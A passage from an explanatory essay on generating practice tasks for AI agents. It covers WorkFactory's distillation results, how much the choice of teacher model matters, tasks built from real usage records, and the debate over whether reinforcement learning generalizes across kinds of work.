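Generated office tasks often contain contradictions. In one example, the agent must choose a supplier of shipping cartons. The demand forecast is in one file and the price tiers are in another, and a summary might include a discount that the quantities don't justify. To avoid this, *WorkFactory* works backward from the result. A recommendation depends on the cost of each supplier, which depends on demand, prices and freight. The system records where the agent will find each of these facts and what it must work out. A trial agent then attempts the task. If a missing freight charge makes the comparison impossible, another agent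 adds the charge but doesn't do the calculation.

A stronger model, GLM-5.3, then completed the tasks, and Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned three Qwen models on its attempts, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for one of these models, which has 35 billion parameters. GDPval-AA compares the work of two models at a time on GDPval tasks and gives each model an Elo rating, as in chess.

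| Test | Before | After | Teacher (GLM-5.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (Elo) | 879 | 1565 | 1646 |
| JobBench | 28.9 | 62.4 | 66.4 |
| Workspace-Bench | 47.1 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | 7.1 | 21.2 | 31.1 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 686 points means the judge would prefer the trained model's work about 98% of the time. The model closed 89% of the gap to its teacher on the first two tests and around 60% on the others.

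Most of the improvement came early. The first 5,000 tasks added 447 Elo points, while going from 75,000 tasks to 110,000 added only 13. The model seems to have learned to persist first and to work efficiently later. Its average attempt grew from 25 turns to 163 after training on 2,000 tasks, then fell to 86 with the full set, even as the results kept improving.

The tasks didn't have to be flawless either. Zeng and colleagues trained copies of the model on 5,000 tasks made with and without their planning and repair steps. The tasks made without these steps raised the model's rating from 879 to 1245, about four-fifths of the total gain. Adding the steps reduced the share of tasks with contradictions between files from 32.8% to 4.8% and raised the rating to 1326. Liu and colleagues found something similar with flawed coding tests.

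The choice of teacher mattered more than the number of tasks. With the same 30,000 tasks, a copy that learned from GLM-5.3 reached 1483, and a copy that learned from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 1248. This 235-point difference is nearly three times what the model gained from about 80,000 further tasks. However, the higher-scoring model isn't always the better teacher. In a small comparison by Aggarwal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 53.5 on computer tasks and Kimi K2.5 scored 39.8, but Kimi's student scored 25.3 and Claude's scored 19.3. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest this is because Kimi shows its full reasoning.

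Some of the improvement in *WorkFactory* may come from imitating a capable agent, regardless of the kind of work. To find out how much, Zeng and colleagues could train another copy of the model on GLM-5.3's attempts at coding tasks and give it the same office tests. They checked that none of the test tasks were in the training data, but the teacher, GLM-5.3, had worked in the same two harnesses as the tests, which probably raised the scores. The four tests also cover only professional work, so they don't measure whether the model got worse at programming.

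### Tasks made from records of use

Generated tasks reflect a developer's or a model's assumptions about what people do at work. DeepSeek also builds tasks from records of real use. Real requests are likely to be vaguer and messier than invented ones, which should make them better practice.

A record of a failed session shows what went wrong but may not contain the right result, so someone still has to create a grader. If accountants gave up on an agent after a few bad experiences, the records will contain little accounting, and training on them could leave the agent weak at it.

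*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that the model matches leading closed models on standard tests of coding and business workflows but falls behind larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. This may be because few early users were scientists, though the model's smaller size is at least as likely an explanation. DeepSeek also claims that the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but that figure depends heavily on which tasks are counted, and people tend to give an agent work they expect it to manage.

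### How quickly other abilities will follow

Mechanize, which sells training tasks and so has a stake in the claim, argues that reinforcement learning will generalize once its environments are numerous and varied enough. There is a precedent in pretraining: early language models usually needed separate training for each job, such as translation or summarizing, but models trained on enough varied text could do many jobs without it. Reinforcement learning may still be at the stage where each job needs its own training.

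In CORECRAFT, practice in one detailed environment improved a large model's work in many unrelated applications, which gives Mechanize's argument some support. *Gym-Anything* is less encouraging, because the model still got only about a quarter of the full gain in unfamiliar software when Aggarwal and colleagues doubled the number of training applications from 50 to 100. Mechanize could reasonably reply that 100 applications are too few and a 2-billion-parameter model is too small, since pretraining also needed scale before broad abilities appeared. A better test would be to train a large model on 100, 1,000 and 3,000 applications and test each version on the same unfamiliar ones. If Mechanize is right, the gain in unfamiliar software should approach the gain in familiar software as the number of training applications grows.

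In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued instead that building practice tasks skill by skill is a sign that models generalize poorly. Someone who knows one spreadsheet program can usually learn another without rehearsing hundreds of tasks in it. If models learned this way, developers would have little reason to buy replicas of so many applications, yet demand for enterprise tasks has grown. DeepSeek's earlier comparison also suggests that practice in code and search did little to improve other kinds of tool use.

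Spending on extra practice doesn't prove that models generalize poorly, because the practice can be worth buying even for a model that generalizes well, just as employers train capable new staff. Weak generalization also doesn't have to mean slow progress. In *WorkFactory*, 5,000 generated tasks produced most of the improvement in office work. If training on other kinds of work gives similar results, developers could add them one after another, and agents would become broadly capable without generalizing as people do.

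Adding missing kinds of work to training depends on producing the tasks cheaply, and some people expect coding agents to build the missing environments themselves. Agents built much of the practice material in *TRACE*, *Agent-World*, *Gym-Anything* and *WorkFactory*. Aggarwal and colleagues report that setting up one application by hand can take an expert weeks, and their agents set up 200. But agents can't copy software or records they have no access to. They are also weak at writing graders, which matters most in domains where good graders are already scarce.

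These results are also limited evidence about the best models, because *Agent-World*, *Gym-Anything* and *WorkFactory* all trained smaller models on the attempts of stronger ones. They show that a small model can quickly catch up in neglected kinds of work when it has a better agent to copy. A leading developer often has no such agent, so it needs expert demonstrations or reinforcement learning on its own model's attempts. *TRACE* and CORECRAFT are closer to that situation. They achieved substantial gains of 15 and 11 points on the work they targeted, but their agents still failed more than half of those tasks.
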